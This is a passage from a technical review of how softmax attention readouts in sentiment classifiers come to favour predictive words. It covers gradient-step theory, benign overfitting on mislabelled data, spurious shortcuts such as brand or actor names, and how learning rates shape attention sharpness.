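As in the two-text example of the previous section, the gap between "superb" and another word then grows like ln t with the training time t. If the gap stayed much smaller than ln t, the gradient would be large enough to widen it further. The norm of the query also grows like ln t, so the gap remains a fixed fraction of the norm, and the query's limiting direction no longer scores the two words equally.

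This argument is exact for the four reviews with orthonormal embeddings and a query that starts at zero, and training selects only "superb" and "dull". With random embeddings, every update for one word also shifts the logits of the others slightly. If positive and negative words have different frequencies, the query can also gain a component along v. A general proof would have to show that these effects never maintain a tie.

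### How large the step and the dimension have to be

Theorem 4.3 requires a step size of at least 4n²T² for n texts of T tokens, and a dimension of at least

(88η² + 111η + 2)⁸.

For the four three-word reviews, the minimum step size is 576 and the dimension must exceed 10⁵⁹, whereas Wu and colleagues used 2,048 dimensions in their experiments. A dataset the size of IMDB, with 50,000 reviews of 239 words each, would need a step size of about 6 × 10¹⁴.

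With a step size of η = 576, "superb" has a sentiment value of 48, so the plain average over three words gives an output of 16 and a loss of about 10⁻⁷. The model has nearly finished fitting the labels before the query learns anything. Training still turns the query toward the predictive words, but the gradient starts out about 125,000 times smaller than after a step of size 24. The theorem describes where the query goes if training continues long enough, in a setting where selection has almost no effect on the loss.

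The required dimension is so large mostly because the proof uses rough bounds. The proof needs the logits to stay nearly equal during the first step, and it ensures this by requiring d^(1/8) to be larger than the expression in brackets. A direct estimate gives a much smaller dimension. The step shifts the logit of "superb" by 48 times p·v, which is typically around 48/√d. Keeping this shift below 0.1 takes about 230,000 dimensions, and the other errors are similar in size. That dimension is still about 100 times the one used in the experiments, so the theorem can't explain why a real model selects predictive words, although the same mechanism may well be at work.

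### What a wrong label changes

Review datasets contain some wrong labels. Suppose the corpus has two copies of "superb film plot", one labelled positive and the other negative. The basic model gives both copies the same output, so it cannot fit both labels. It can fit a wrong label only if something distinguishes that text from the correctly labelled ones, such as an actor's name that occurs nowhere else.

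Signed frequency does not distinguish a name that occurs in only one training text from a real opinion word. The name occurs under only one label, so it counts as completely predictive. If the text is mislabelled as negative, the name can acquire a negative sentiment value, and the query can learn to rank it above "superb". In a language model's hidden states, even common words have slightly different vectors in each text, so every text has features that a probe can memorize.

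Theorists usually represent these features by random vectors. They call overfitting *benign* when a model fits all its training labels, including the wrong ones, and still classifies new texts almost as well as possible. Overfitting is harmful when fitting the wrong labels makes the model less accurate on new texts.

### Training the query and the output vector together

*Benign Overfitting in Single-Head Attention* (Magen, Shang and colleagues, 2024) studies texts with one signal token and T − 1 noise tokens. The signal token is one of two orthogonal vectors of length ρ, depending on the true label. The noise tokens are random vectors of length about √d, orthogonal to both signals and unrelated to the label. A small share of the training labels is wrong. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the length of a signal token divided by that of a noise token, or ρ/√d.

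The query and the output vector both start at zero. The first gradient step adds the tokens of texts labeled positive to the output vector and subtracts the tokens of texts labeled negative. About half of the n texts contribute the same signal vector, whereas each noise vector comes from a single text. When the model classifies one of its training texts, the signal token contributes in proportion to nρ²/2 (slightly less because of the wrong labels), and the text's own noise tokens contribute in proportion to (T − 1)d.

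The signal and noise contributions both support the label in a correctly labelled text, but they oppose each other in a mislabelled one. If the squared SNR exceeds roughly 2(T − 1)/n, the signal is stronger, so after one step the model predicts the true labels of the mislabelled texts rather than the labels they were given.

After the first step, the query is still zero because its gradient is zero while the output vector is zero. In the second step, the mislabelled texts have the largest errors, so each one has more influence than a correctly labelled text. Their noise tokens gain strength in the output vector, and the query shifts weight from the signal token to these noise tokens. By Theorem 5, the model now fits every training label, including the wrong ones. A new text contains new noise tokens that are nearly orthogonal to the memorized ones, so the signal token still determines its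 label.

The theorem also bounds the attention weights in terms of the signal strength, c = ρ√(n/d). In mislabelled texts, the noise tokens together get at least 1 − 1/(1 + (T − 1)c²) of the weight. In correctly labelled texts, the signal token gets at least 1/(1 + (T − 1)c^2.1). With two tokens and c = 6, the smallest value the theorem allows, these bounds are 97% and 2%. A separate remark raises the second bound to 1/T for constant c, which guarantees the signal token only an equal share or more. The proof therefore gives a much stronger guarantee for noise tokens in mislabelled texts than for the signal token in correctly labelled ones.

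In a simulation with 200 two-token texts, 40,000 dimensions and 5% wrong labels, after two training steps attention concentrated on the signal in correctly labelled texts and on the noise in mislabelled ones. With a smaller step size, the model learned in the same order but took about 150 steps.

Magen and colleagues prove similar results for max-margin solutions, which roughly correspond to long training with weight decay. Theorem 8 covers the solution that maximizes the margin under limits on the norms of the query and output vector, and Theorem 10 covers the one that minimizes the norms for a given margin. If the SNR is at least a constant times 1/√n, both solutions fit all the training labels. Their error on new texts with equally noisy labels approaches the share of wrong labels, which even a perfect classifier could not avoid. The proof of Theorem 8 compares the solution with one that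 selects the signal token in every correctly labelled text and a noise token in every mislabelled text.

Theorem 12 shows that the SNR condition is necessary for two-token texts. If the SNR is below a small constant times 1/√n, the max-margin solution still fits all the training labels but misclassifies at least 1/16 of new, correctly labeled texts. In simulations with five tokens, the boundary was close to a squared SNR of 2.1/n. With 100 training texts, a signal vector would therefore need to be about 14% as long as a noise vector.

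These theorems also require the number of dimensions, d, to be larger than the square of the number of training texts, n², by a constant and a logarithmic factor, so that noise tokens from different texts barely overlap. For 50,000 reviews, n² is 2.5 billion, far more than the number of dimensions in any language model's hidden states. The theorems are more relevant to probes trained on a few dozen examples.

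### Attention alone can fit wrong labels

When training also adjusts the output vector, it is hard to tell how much of the memorization happens in the attention. *Benign Overfitting in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism* (Sakamoto and Sato, 2024) therefore fixes an output vector that already assigns suitable sentiment values and trains only the query and the key-query matrix.

With the output vector fixed, the model can fit a wrong label only by attending to a token whose sentiment value matches that label. The data of Magen and colleagues may contain no such token, because the noise tokens are orthogonal to the signals and would have a sentiment value of zero. Sakamoto and Sato add random noise to every token and include weakly relevant tokens, one of which points toward the opposite label. That token is like "terrific" in the negative IMDB review. If someone had mislabelled that review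 as positive, the model could fit the label by attending to "terrific".

In a correctly labelled text, learning the signal and memorizing the text's noise both raise the weight on the relevant token. In a mislabelled text, the signal still raises this weight, while memorization lowers it. Theorem 4.1 distinguishes two cases:

- If the squared SNR is much larger than 1/n, the signal dominates. There is a point in training at which the model fits all correct labels and none of the wrong ones, and its error on new texts is small.
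- If the squared SNR is much smaller than 1/n, memorization dominates. In mislabelled texts, the weight on the relevant token first falls, and then the weight on the confusing token rises until the model fits the wrong label. With enough further training, the error on new texts is also small.

In Theorem 12 of Magen and colleagues, a weak signal leads to harmful overfitting. The second case has a different outcome because Sakamoto and Sato's output vector is correct from the start and cannot memorize anything.

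| Signal-to-noise ratio | Training the query and output vector | Training only the attention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Well above 1/√n | Fits wrong labels; accurate on new texts | Ignores wrong labels; accurate on new texts |
| Well below 1/√n | Fits wrong labels; at least 1/16 errors on new texts | Fits wrong labels; accurate on new texts after long training |

In the bottom right cell, the theorem requires the squared SNR to be at least of order d^(−1/4), so the benign case needs d to be much larger than n⁴, which is 160,000 for 20 texts. If the squared SNR is far below d^(−1/2), the overlaps between random noise vectors hide the signal and overfitting becomes harmful.

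Once a correctly labelled text has nearly all its attention weight on the relevant token, it hardly affects the query. A few mislabelled texts whose weights are still spread out can then dominate the gradient. The share of wrong labels alone therefore doesn't determine which way the query moves, so the proof has to track the attention weights in both groups throughout training.

### Accuracy on new texts can arrive late

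In the benign case, the model fits the training labels long before it becomes accurate on new texts. Sakamoto and Sato show that the logit of the signal grows at least in proportion to n·SNR² times the logarithm of the training time. The signal stands out from the noise in new texts once this product is large enough, which takes time of order exp(1/(n·SNR²)). If n·SNR² is 0.1, this factor is about 22,000. They relate the delay to grokking, in which a network suddenly generalizes long after it has memorized its training data.

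They illustrate the three outcomes with 20 synthetic texts of eight tokens, 20% of them mislabelled:

| Dimension | Length of the signal | n·SNR² | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.1 | 100% | 87% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 80% | 100% |

In the last row, the model fits exactly the 80% of labels that are correct. In the first row, it sometimes fits a wrong label by selecting an irrelevant token rather than the confusing one. The benign case occurs here at n·SNR² = 4, although the theorem places it well below 1. The theorem leaves out constant factors, so it does not predict where the boundaries lie in a dataset of this size.

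Sakamoto and Sato also tested BERT on two text datasets with 10% wrong labels, training only a newly initialized final attention layer for 2,000 epochs. On AG-news, which sorts news articles by topic, training loss rounded to 0.00 at every dataset size, while test accuracy fell from 83.6% with 20 training texts to 82.2% with 200 and 77.6% with 1,000. They interpret this as harmful overfitting. On TREC, which sorts questions by type, training loss rose from 0.00 to 0.05 over the same range and test accuracy stayed between 78% and 80%, which fits the prediction that a model with more data memorizes less. But they could not measure the signal-to-noise ratio of either dataset, and the theorem does not explain why accuracy on AG-news fell with more training texts.

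## Which words get the attention in real reviews?

In models trained on real reviews, most of the words with the largest attention logits occur much more often under one label than the other. It makes little difference which label that is. Many of these words express an opinion, but others can name brands, kitchen tools or actors, because training only uses how words and labels occur together in the dataset.

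### One-layer models of IMDB and Yelp reviews

Wu and colleagues tested their theory on the 50,000 IMDB film reviews and on a sample of Yelp reviews. They used only Yelp reviews of 1,000 to 1,500 characters so that the two datasets would be similar in review length. They labelled reviews with one or two stars as negative and four or five stars as positive, and dropped three-star reviews. The IMDB data has no middling reviews either. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2017) found in *Sentiment Classification with Word Attention based on Weakly Supervised Learning* that every IMDB review is rated 1 to 4 or 7 to 10, and that about 40% have the lowest or highest rating.

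Wu and colleagues then removed punctuation and stop words (very common words such as "the"), reduced the remaining words to their stems, and split the result into tokens with BERT's tokenizer. Finally, they deleted tokens that occurred fewer than 50 times.

The experiments fall well outside the theorems' conditions. Wu and colleagues trained all parameters together for 500 passes through the data, using the AdamW optimizer and 2,048 dimensions. The weight decay was only 10⁻⁸, so it did little to stop the query from growing. Real reviews also contain many predictive words, often for both labels.

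To measure how one-sided a word's use is, the paper takes its count in positive reviews, n₊, and its count in negative reviews, n₋, and computes the posterior difference

δ = (n₊ − n₋) / (n₊ + n₋).

A word's δ is 1 if it occurs only in positive reviews, −1 if it occurs only in negative reviews, and 0 if it is irrelevant. Wu and colleagues plotted every token's sentiment value and logit against δ. On both datasets, the sentiment value follows δ and the logit follows |δ|. A word with 90% of its occurrences in negative reviews therefore gets about as large a logit as one with 90% in positive reviews, although their sentiment values have opposite signs. The covariance rule predicts this, since both words have high token scores in most of the reviews that contain them.

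The evidence consists of these plots. The paper gives no correlation coefficients or accuracy figures for them, and it does not test whether predictions change when the top-ranked words are removed. It also reports logits for the whole vocabulary rather than attention weights within reviews, so it does not show how much of a review's attention weight goes to the top-ranked words.

### Rare and common words

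The theory of the first gradient step uses signed frequency rather than the posterior difference. The two are closely related, because a word's signed frequency is its posterior difference multiplied by its share of all tokens in the dataset. But they can rank words very differently. Here are two invented words in a dataset of 12 million tokens, about the size of IMDB before preprocessing:

| Word | Count in positive reviews | Count in negative reviews | Posterior difference | Signed frequency |
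| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare | 57 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.0000045 |
| Common | 33,000 | 27,000 | 0.1 | 0.0005 |

The first gradient step moves the common word's embedding 111 times as far along v as the rare word's. But by the end of training, the rare word appears from the plots to have the larger sentiment value and logit.

Wu and colleagues chose the posterior difference because it gives clearer plots on real data. There is also a reason to expect it to fit a fully trained model better. By the same calculation as for "best" in SST2, a word that occurred once per review and had all the weight there would reach a sentiment value of

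log(n₊/n₋) = log((1 + δ)/(1 − δ)).

This is 2.9 for the rare word and 0.2 for the common one, and it depends on the counts only through δ. A word's frequency affects how quickly its embedding gets there, so frequent words lead early in training. AdamW probably reduces this lead, since it divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. The plots therefore fit the late stage of training but do not directly test whether the first step is proportional to signed frequency.

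The posterior difference is unreliable for very rare words. A word that occurs once always has a δ of 1 or −1. A word unrelated to sentiment that occurs in 50 reviews will still typically have a δ of about 0.14 in either direction by chance.

### What the preprocessing hides

Deleting tokens with fewer than 50 occurrences removes most of these accidental cases. It also removes the rare names that a model could use to memorize single reviews, so the plots do not show how much attention those names would get.

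The stop-word list also matters because many standard lists contain negations, but the paper does not name the one used. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *Stopword List* includes "not", "nor", "nothing" and "well". According to Socket's *revised-stopwords* page, which offers a replacement list for sentiment analysis, the default list in the Python library NLTK includes "not", "won't", "very" and "most". Removing "not" turns "not good" into "good". Some negations might still survive, for example if removing the apostrophe turns "don't" into "dont", which is not on the list.

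In any case, the one-layer model could not have learned to reverse the sentiment of "good" after "not", because its labels always match those of a word count. But it could have treated "not" as a mildly negative word. It is unknown whether "not" would then have ranked high or low.

Stemming merges words that differ in sentiment. The Porter stemmer reduces "wonderful" to "wonder", so praise for a wonderful film and a complaint that begins "I wonder why" both add to the count for "wonder". Stanford course slides on sentiment analysis have a section on "the dangers of stemming". Some stems, such as "terribl", are not English words, and BERT's tokenizer may split them further, so some points in the plots may represent fragments of words.

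### Synthetic texts with eight levels of importance

Wu and colleagues also trained the one-layer model on synthetic texts, which need no preprocessing. Each text has 256 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, of which 964 are irrelevant. The other words lean positive or negative at one of eight levels. At the lowest level, 45% of a word's occurrences are under the opposite label, and at the highest level only 2% are. The absolute posterior differences therefore range from 0.1 to 0.96. (The printed formula for the group sizes gives a total of only 1,538 words. Raising its exponent by one gives exactly 2,048.)

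About 13 of the 256 tokens in a text (5%) are predictive. All predictive words are equally frequent, so signed frequency and posterior difference rank them in the same order. After training, the sentiment values clearly separated positive from negative words, and words at higher levels had larger logits.

None of these words is completely predictive and each text has several of them, so the ranking does not depend on the theorem's strict assumption about the data. However, the classification task is easy because, on average, about 12 of the 13 predictive tokens support the correct label. A simple word count would classify almost every text correctly. As in the example with 100 neutral words added to "the film superb", attention is useful here mainly because it stops the other 243 tokens from diluting the output.

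### Adding a second layer

For the IMDB and Yelp data, Wu and colleagues trained a two-layer model as well. Its first layer gives every token a new vector in three steps:

1. It takes the dot product of the token's embedding with every embedding in the review and applies the softmax.
2. It averages the embeddings with these weights and adds the token's own embedding.
3. It normalizes the result to a standard mean and variance.

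The model then applies the learned query to these new vectors as before. With the same training settings, the loss fell to around 10⁻⁵, compared with around 10⁻¹ for the one-layer model. If every review had the same loss, these values would correspond to probabilities of about 0.99999 and 0.90 for the correct label.

At an average loss of 10⁻⁵, the model has probably fitted every training label, including any wrong ones, because the losses of 50,000 reviews would add up to only 0.5, and a single misclassified review contributes at least 0.69. A one-layer model is less able to do this because it has only one word weight for each of the roughly 30,000 tokens in BERT's vocabulary. Without test accuracy, we cannot tell how much of the second layer's advantage comes from learning patterns that hold for new reviews and how much comes from memorization.

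The first layer makes each word's vector depend on which other words the review contains. The improvement cannot come from word order, because the layer has no position codes and shuffling the words of a review leaves the output unchanged.

The plots for the two-layer model look much like those for the one-layer model. But they show the dot products of p and v with the original embeddings, while the model computes its logits from the first layer's output vectors. A word with a high value in the plot tends to have a high logit, since the first layer adds the original embedding back in, but the logit varies from review to review.

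Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only how often tokens occur, not how they relate to each other. They conjecture that in deeper models, the early layers learn these relations and the later layers classify using the statistics of short token combinations. "Not good" would then be a single predictive unit.

### Earlier results with nearly the same readout

Sun and Lu had run similar experiments in 2020 and also reported test accuracy. They used the same posterior difference to group words and the same one-layer readout, except that they divided the logits by a scaling factor λ. They kept all tokens in training and mentioned no stemming or frequency cutoff. After training, they compared words whose absolute posterior difference was above 0.5 with words whose difference was below 0.1, and left out the rest. The plots by Wu and colleagues include the words in between.

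With 100-dimensional embeddings and λ = 10, positive words generally had positive sentiment values and negative words negative ones. Both groups had larger logits than neutral words. The models with this pattern also classified new reviews well, with test accuracy of 89.2% on IMDB and 82.2% on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of sentences from film reviews.

It depends on the scaling factor, however:

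| Scaling factor λ | Accuracy on SST | Accuracy on IMDB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 55.3% | 55.5% |
| 1 | 74.4% | 79.5% |
| 10 | 82.2% | 89.2% |
| 100 | 81.2% | 89.3% |
| 10,000 | 79.6% | 89.3% |

Setting λ to 0.001 multiplies the dot products by 1,000, so the softmax probably gives almost all the weight to one arbitrary word from the start, and the query then learns very slowly. At λ = 100, positive words in SST ended up with smaller logits than neutral ones, which is the effect Sun and Lu derived for the overlap p·v. Accuracy barely fell, because the weights were nearly uniform and the sentiment values of predictive words had grown. When the researchers penalized the overlap during training, positive and negative words generally had larger logits than neutral words even at large λ, but accuracy did not improve noticeably.

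Sun and Lu also found that predictive words in SST test sentences usually had larger average attention weights than neutral words. In the text "is this progress", all three words had negative logits, but "progress" had the highest and so got most of the weight. A word with a low logit can therefore get a large weight if the other words' logits are even lower.

### Names, brands and ratings

A word is predictive if its use differs between the labels in the training data, whatever the reason. Slides from a talk at AKBC, a conference on knowledge bases, give the example of "Titanic". Famous films tend to get good reviews, so the title can be correlated with positive labels even though it does not make a review positive. A model trained only on labelled reviews has no direct way to distinguish this correlation from the one between "great" and positive labels. Researchers call correlations like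 the one with "Titanic" spurious correlations or shortcuts.

In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2021) looked for shortcuts among the words that get the most attention in BERT. They averaged the last layer's [CLS] attention weights for each word and lowered the scores of rare words. Three annotators per word then judged whether the word determined the sentiment of example sentences. Words that did not counted as shortcuts.

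| Reviews | Some of the words with the most attention | Shortcuts among the top 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 film sentences | terrific, impeccable, exhilarating | 2% |
| Yelp | Awesome, Definitely, is | 18% |
| Amazon kitchen products | utensils, thermometer, Cuisinart | 78% |

The kitchen result is the clearest example of attention to shortcuts, because the model attended most to products and brands even though it was trained on 80,000 kitchen reviews. The Yelp list also includes shortcuts, such as "burgers" and "patio" further down, but it comes from a model trained on film sentences, so it does not show what a model learns from Yelp labels.

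In BERT's last layer, the vector at "utensils" also contains information from the surrounding words, so attention to it might actually pick up an opinion expressed nearby. But some shortcuts did affect predictions directly. Replacing "bread" with "loaf" in one negative kitchen review changed the prediction to positive. Masking the identified shortcuts during training raised the kitchen model's accuracy on film sentences only slightly, from 71.5% to 72.8%.

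Planting a shortcut gives stronger evidence because the researchers know the planted word has nothing to do with the opinion. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) inserted one actor's name into positive IMDB reviews and another's into negative ones, then trained GPT-2, an older language model, to classify short excerpts. Only about 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews contained a planted name. When the name in a test review contradicted the review's sentiment, accuracy was on average 33 percentage points lower than with the original names. For negative reviews, it fell from 70% to 33%.

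Frequency mattered even though each name occurred under only one label. The drop was 11 points when 0.1% of the training reviews contained a planted name and 72 points when 1% did. So a posterior difference of 1 or −1 does not make a word influential if the word is too rare in the training data. Wu and colleagues' frequency cutoff would not exclude such names, because 0.3% of 50,000 reviews is 150 reviews, or 75 for each of two names.

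Eshuijs and colleagues also identified attention heads in the later layers that push the model toward one label. The most important of these gave more attention to the planted names than to random names of the same length. *LoRA Users Beware* (2025) reports that when fine-tuned language models rely on a few planted tokens, their attention becomes more concentrated. It therefore proposes a drop in attention entropy, a measure of how evenly the weights are spread, as a warning sign.

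Some shortcuts occur naturally in review data. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had people edit texts just enough to reverse their labels. Sentiment classifiers trained on the originals failed on the edited versions and were sensitive to mentions of a film's genre. Training on both versions reduced this sensitivity. Ratings in the text can also be shortcuts. According to Google Research's *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, "7 out of 10" can be enough for a model to predict a positive label even if the rest of the review is negative.

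Neutral words can also help predict a review's sentiment, because they reflect what the reviewer chose to discuss. Lee and colleagues scored words by their contribution to a convolutional network's decision, without a learned query. In one version of the network, "plot", "acting" and "script" were among the words that most often scored highly in negative IMDB reviews, alongside "awful" and "boring". For positive reviews, the list included "story" and "comedy".

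### Comparison with human readers

If attention selects the words that matter for sentiment, it might resemble how people read. In *Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?*, Zhao, Zhang and Zhang (2022) compared attention with human reading using eye-tracking data from twelve people who read the 400 film-review sentences in ZuCo and seven who read the 392 sentences in ETSA-II. Their model was close to the basic readout. It passed each word vector through tanh, took the dot product with a learned query, and used no recurrent layer.

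Of the four words with the most attention in a sentence, about 50% were also among the readers' top four in ZuCo, and about 40% in ETSA-II. In an 18-word sentence, two random rankings would share 22% of their top four words on average. But some of the overlap is probably because both the model and the readers give little attention to words like "the" and "a". If nine of the 18 words are of this kind, two otherwise unrelated rankings would share 44%.

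The types of words are more informative. The table divides each type's share of the top four words by its share of the whole sentence, so a value of 1 means no preference. The readers' values are based on total reading time.

| Type of word | Model, ZuCo | Readers, ZuCo | Model, ETSA-II | Readers, ETSA-II |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adjectives | 1.66 | 1.94 | 2.51 | 1.66 |
| Adverbs | 1.05 | 1.47 | 1.90 | 1.27 |
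| Nouns | 1.59 | 1.48 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Verbs | 1.43 | 1.21 | 1.13 | 1.28 |

Both the model and the readers favour adjectives, and in ETSA-II the model's preference is much stronger. The model also attends more than the readers do to positive words in positive sentences and to negative words in negative ones.

The rankings of all words in a sentence did not correlate strongly. Zhao and colleagues averaged the absolute values of the correlations, which makes even unrelated rankings look somewhat similar. Random weights, for example, had an average correlation with the model's weights of 0.22 in ZuCo and 0.20 in ETSA-II.

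Reading time is also an imperfect measure of sentiment. In "the film often achieves a mesmerizing poetry", readers spent 33% of their time on "mesmerizing" but also 23% on "achieves", which is a weak clue to whether the film is good. The ZuCo readers were reading normally and had to rate the film for only 47 of the 400 sentences. A close match with their eye movements would make the model's attention more plausible to people, but it would not show that the classifier relied on the same words.

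## Can a classifier be accurate without attending to the predictive words?

A classifier can be accurate without attending to the predictive words. If each word has one fixed embedding, every attention readout has a counterpart that weights all words equally and predicts the same label as the original on every possible text. High accuracy therefore isn't evidence that a classifier attends to the predictive words. How sharp the attention becomes in a given training run depends largely on whether the query or the output side learns faster.

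### The uniform twin

Suppose a trained readout gives each word w a logit a_w and a sentiment value c_w. Its *uniform twin* is the same model with every logit replaced by 0 and every sentiment value replaced by exp(a_w) c_w. The new sentiment values are the word weights of the equivalent word count from earlier, so the twin always predicts the same label as the original.

In an example vocabulary of three words, "superb" has a logit of 2 and a sentiment value of 3, "dull" has a logit of 1 and a value of −3, and "film" has a logit of 0 and a value of 0.1. In the twin classifier, all three logits are 0 and the sentiment values are 22.17, −8.15 and 0.1, respectively.

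| Text | Weight on the first word, original | Weight on the first word, twin | Output, original | Output, twin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| superb film | 0.88 | 0.50 | 2.65 | 11.13 |
| dull film film | 0.58 | 0.33 | −1.69 | −2.65 |
| superb dull dull | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 1.95 |
| superb dull dull dull | 0.48 | 0.25 | −0.15 | −0.57 |

In both models, one "superb" outweighs two occurrences of "dull" but not three.

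The weights don't have to be uniform. For any logits b_w, setting the sentiment values to exp(a_w − b_w) c_w preserves every label. If we give "film" a logit of 5 and the other two words a logit of 0, "film" gets 99% of the weight in "superb film", but the output is 0.15, which is still positive. So a readout can put almost all its weight on an irrelevant word and still classify every text as before.

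### What the twin does not preserve

The twin divides the same sum by the number of tokens instead of by Σ_j exp(a_j), so its output equals the original output multiplied by the average of exp(a_i) over the text. In the table, this factor ranges from 1.6 to 4.3. Dividing all the twin's sentiment values by a constant would bring the two models' outputs closer, but no single constant would make them equal on all four texts.

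The losses therefore differ as well. If all four predictions are correct, the average loss is 0.34 for the original and 0.16 for the twin. If "superb film" is instead a sarcastic negative review, the averages are 1.00 and 2.94, because the twin is much more confident in its wrong prediction. Gradient descent lowers the loss, so it can move the weights toward one of two models even when both make the same predictions.

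The twin may also need very large sentiment values. Suppose a review of 239 tokens has one opinion word, attention gives that word 90% of the weight, and all other sentiment values are zero. A plain average gives the word only 1/239 of the weight, so its sentiment value must be 215 times as large to produce the same output. Weight decay would penalize such a large value.

Real reviews usually contain many opinion words, so a plain average does not need such extreme values. This fits Sun and Lu's finding that IMDB accuracy was high even with nearly uniform weights. They saw the same pattern with newsgroup posts. At scaling factors of 10 and 10,000, accuracy was 92.8% both times on hockey versus baseball, and 93.4% and 94.5%, respectively, on a three-topic task. With a recurrent layer below the readout, IMDB accuracy was 87.8% and 88.4%.

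In their plots for the SST film sentences, raising the scaling factor from 10 to 100 shrinks the range of the attention logits from roughly ±2 to about ±0.1 and widens the range of the sentiment values from roughly ±10 to ±20. With the larger factor, training alone moved the model closer to uniform attention.

### Two quantities that can both reduce the loss

When training can change both the attention and the values being averaged, it somewhat favors selection. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* proves that, in a stylized classification task, gradient flow on both parts converges to putting all the attention weight on one token, even though many solutions with more evenly spread weight represent the same predictor. But this result describes the limit of training, and a model can reach a very low loss long before its attention is sharp.

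Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, analyze how the two parts develop together. Their model has one self-attention layer and predicts the next word, with the last word supplying the query. A query-key matrix, which corresponds to the query p in the basic readout, produces the attention logits. An output-value matrix, which corresponds to the output vector v, turns the averaged word vectors into a prediction.

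The texts belong to M equally likely classes, and each class has b words that occur in no other class. Each text has m positions with words drawn from its class's b words and n positions with background words. For example, "cat" and "mat" could belong to one class and "dog" and "rug" to another, while "sat" and "on" occur in both. The class-specific words correspond to "superb" and "dull" in sentiment classification.

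The theorem makes strong assumptions. The vectors of class-specific words are orthogonal to each other and to all background words, and the background vectors average to zero. Both matrices start at zero, and training follows gradient flow on the expected loss. All class-specific words then share one logit a, all background words keep a logit of 0, and the output-value matrix keeps a fixed direction and only grows. We can call its size the output strength u. The class-specific words together get the weight

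q = m exp(a) / (m exp(a) + n),

and the model gives the correct class the probability

exp(qu) / (exp(qu) + M − 1).

The loss depends only on the product qu. Strong attention with a modest output strength gives the same loss as weak attention with a large one, much as in the twin construction. The two quantities change at the rates

du/dt = η_out q / [b (exp(qu) + M − 1)],

da/dt = η_query (M − 1) q(1 − q) u / [M b² (exp(qu) + M − 1)],

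where η_out and η_query are the learning rates of the two matrices.

Both rates contain the factor 1/(exp(qu) + M − 1), which is proportional to the probability of a wrong answer. This factor shrinks exponentially as the product qu grows, so both parts slow down. The logit's rate also contains the factor q(1 − q), which comes from the covariance rule. It is proportional to u as well, because shifting attention to certain words does not help until the output side can use them.

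### Why slow output learning sharpens attention

If the output strength grows quickly, the model soon predicts the right class even with nearly uniform attention weights. The error signal then disappears, and the logit stops growing before attention becomes sharp. With slower growth, the errors persist and keep pushing attention toward the class-specific words, so the model reaches the same loss with a larger q and a smaller u.

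Dividing the second equation by the first cancels the error signal and leaves

da/du = r (M − 1)(1 − q) u / (Mb), with r = η_query/η_out.

Vashisht and Ramaswamy prove that u grows like log t, where t is the training time. As long as q stays below 1 by some fixed amount, the logit a grows like r (log t)². The square appears because da/du is proportional to u. This growth cannot last, because the rising logit eventually brings q close to 1.

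They derive upper and lower bounds from this equation, but it can also be solved exactly. Starting from a = u = 0, the solution is

a + (m/n)(exp(a) − 1) = r (M − 1) u² / (2Mb).

This has the same form as the relationship Lu and colleagues found between a topic word's logit and the length of its embedding, except that it adds the ratio r.

The table uses the formula to compare models that have all reached a loss of 0.001, so each gives the correct class a probability of 0.999. The other values come from Vashisht and Ramaswamy's simulations, which have 5 classes, 50 words per class, 5 class-specific positions and 50 background positions.

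| Ratio of learning rates r | Logit of class-specific words | Their total weight | Output strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.33 | 12% | 67.9 |
| 1 | 2.08 | 44% | 18.7 |
| 100 | 6.24 | 98% | 8.5 |

Uniform attention would give the class-specific words 9% of the attention. With a ratio of 0.01, the model classifies almost perfectly even though its attention is still close to uniform. This agrees with the simulations, in which attention stayed close to uniform at r = 0.01 and the class-specific words' share came close to 1 at r = 100.

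Earlier work often assumed how fast the output layer learns relative to the attention. *Scan and Snap* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the output layer learns faster, and proves that attention starts uniform and gradually moves toward words that are distinctive for one next word, and away from words that occur with many. So attention can still select words to some extent when the output layer learns faster. But Wu and colleagues point out that attention in that model does not concentrate entirely on one word.

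### Splitting the output matrix has a similar effect

How fast each part learns depends on how it is parameterized as well as on its learning rate. Transformers usually train the output-value matrix as a product of two matrices. Vashisht and Ramaswamy show that, from a balanced start, this multiplies the gradient step by a factor proportional to the size of the product, so the matrix's effective learning rate increases as the matrix grows. The same holds for the query-key matrix when it is trained as a product of a key matrix and a query matrix.

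One experiment tested all four combinations of split and merged matrices on a synthetic task with four classes and texts of 64 tokens, training each model until the loss was below about 0.001. All the models predicted confidently. With merged output matrices, attention concentrated on the class-specific words. With both parts split, as in a standard transformer, the model made many correct predictions while placing little attention on these words. Raising the learning rate of the query-key part sharpened attention in all four versions.

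In one experiment, the attention was held fixed and only the output side was trained. With split output matrices, the loss came close to zero when the class-specific words had 20% of the attention weight. Above about 40%, sharper attention barely reduced the loss further. With a merged output matrix, the loss fell more slowly, so increasing the weight on these words kept reducing it over a much wider range.

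### Changing the learning rate on real text

Vashisht and Ramaswamy then trained pairs of models on three datasets in which the relevant words are known. In HateXplain, annotators labelled posts as hate speech, offensive or normal and marked the words they considered decisive. In the subject-verb agreement dataset, the model has to decide whether a verb should be singular or plural. SQuAD contains questions about passages, with the answers marked in the text. The models had one layer for the first two datasets and six for SQuAD.

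Within each pair, only the learning rate of the query-key part differed. The researchers chose the multiplier by validation performance, not by how the attention looked. The second column below shows the share of cases in which the relevant words got more than half of the attention.

| Dataset and multiplier | Attention mostly on relevant words | Test performance | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
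| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HateXplain, 30× | 0.0% → 43.5% | 55.7% → 56.9% | 0.41 → 0.32 | 0.40 → 0.48 |
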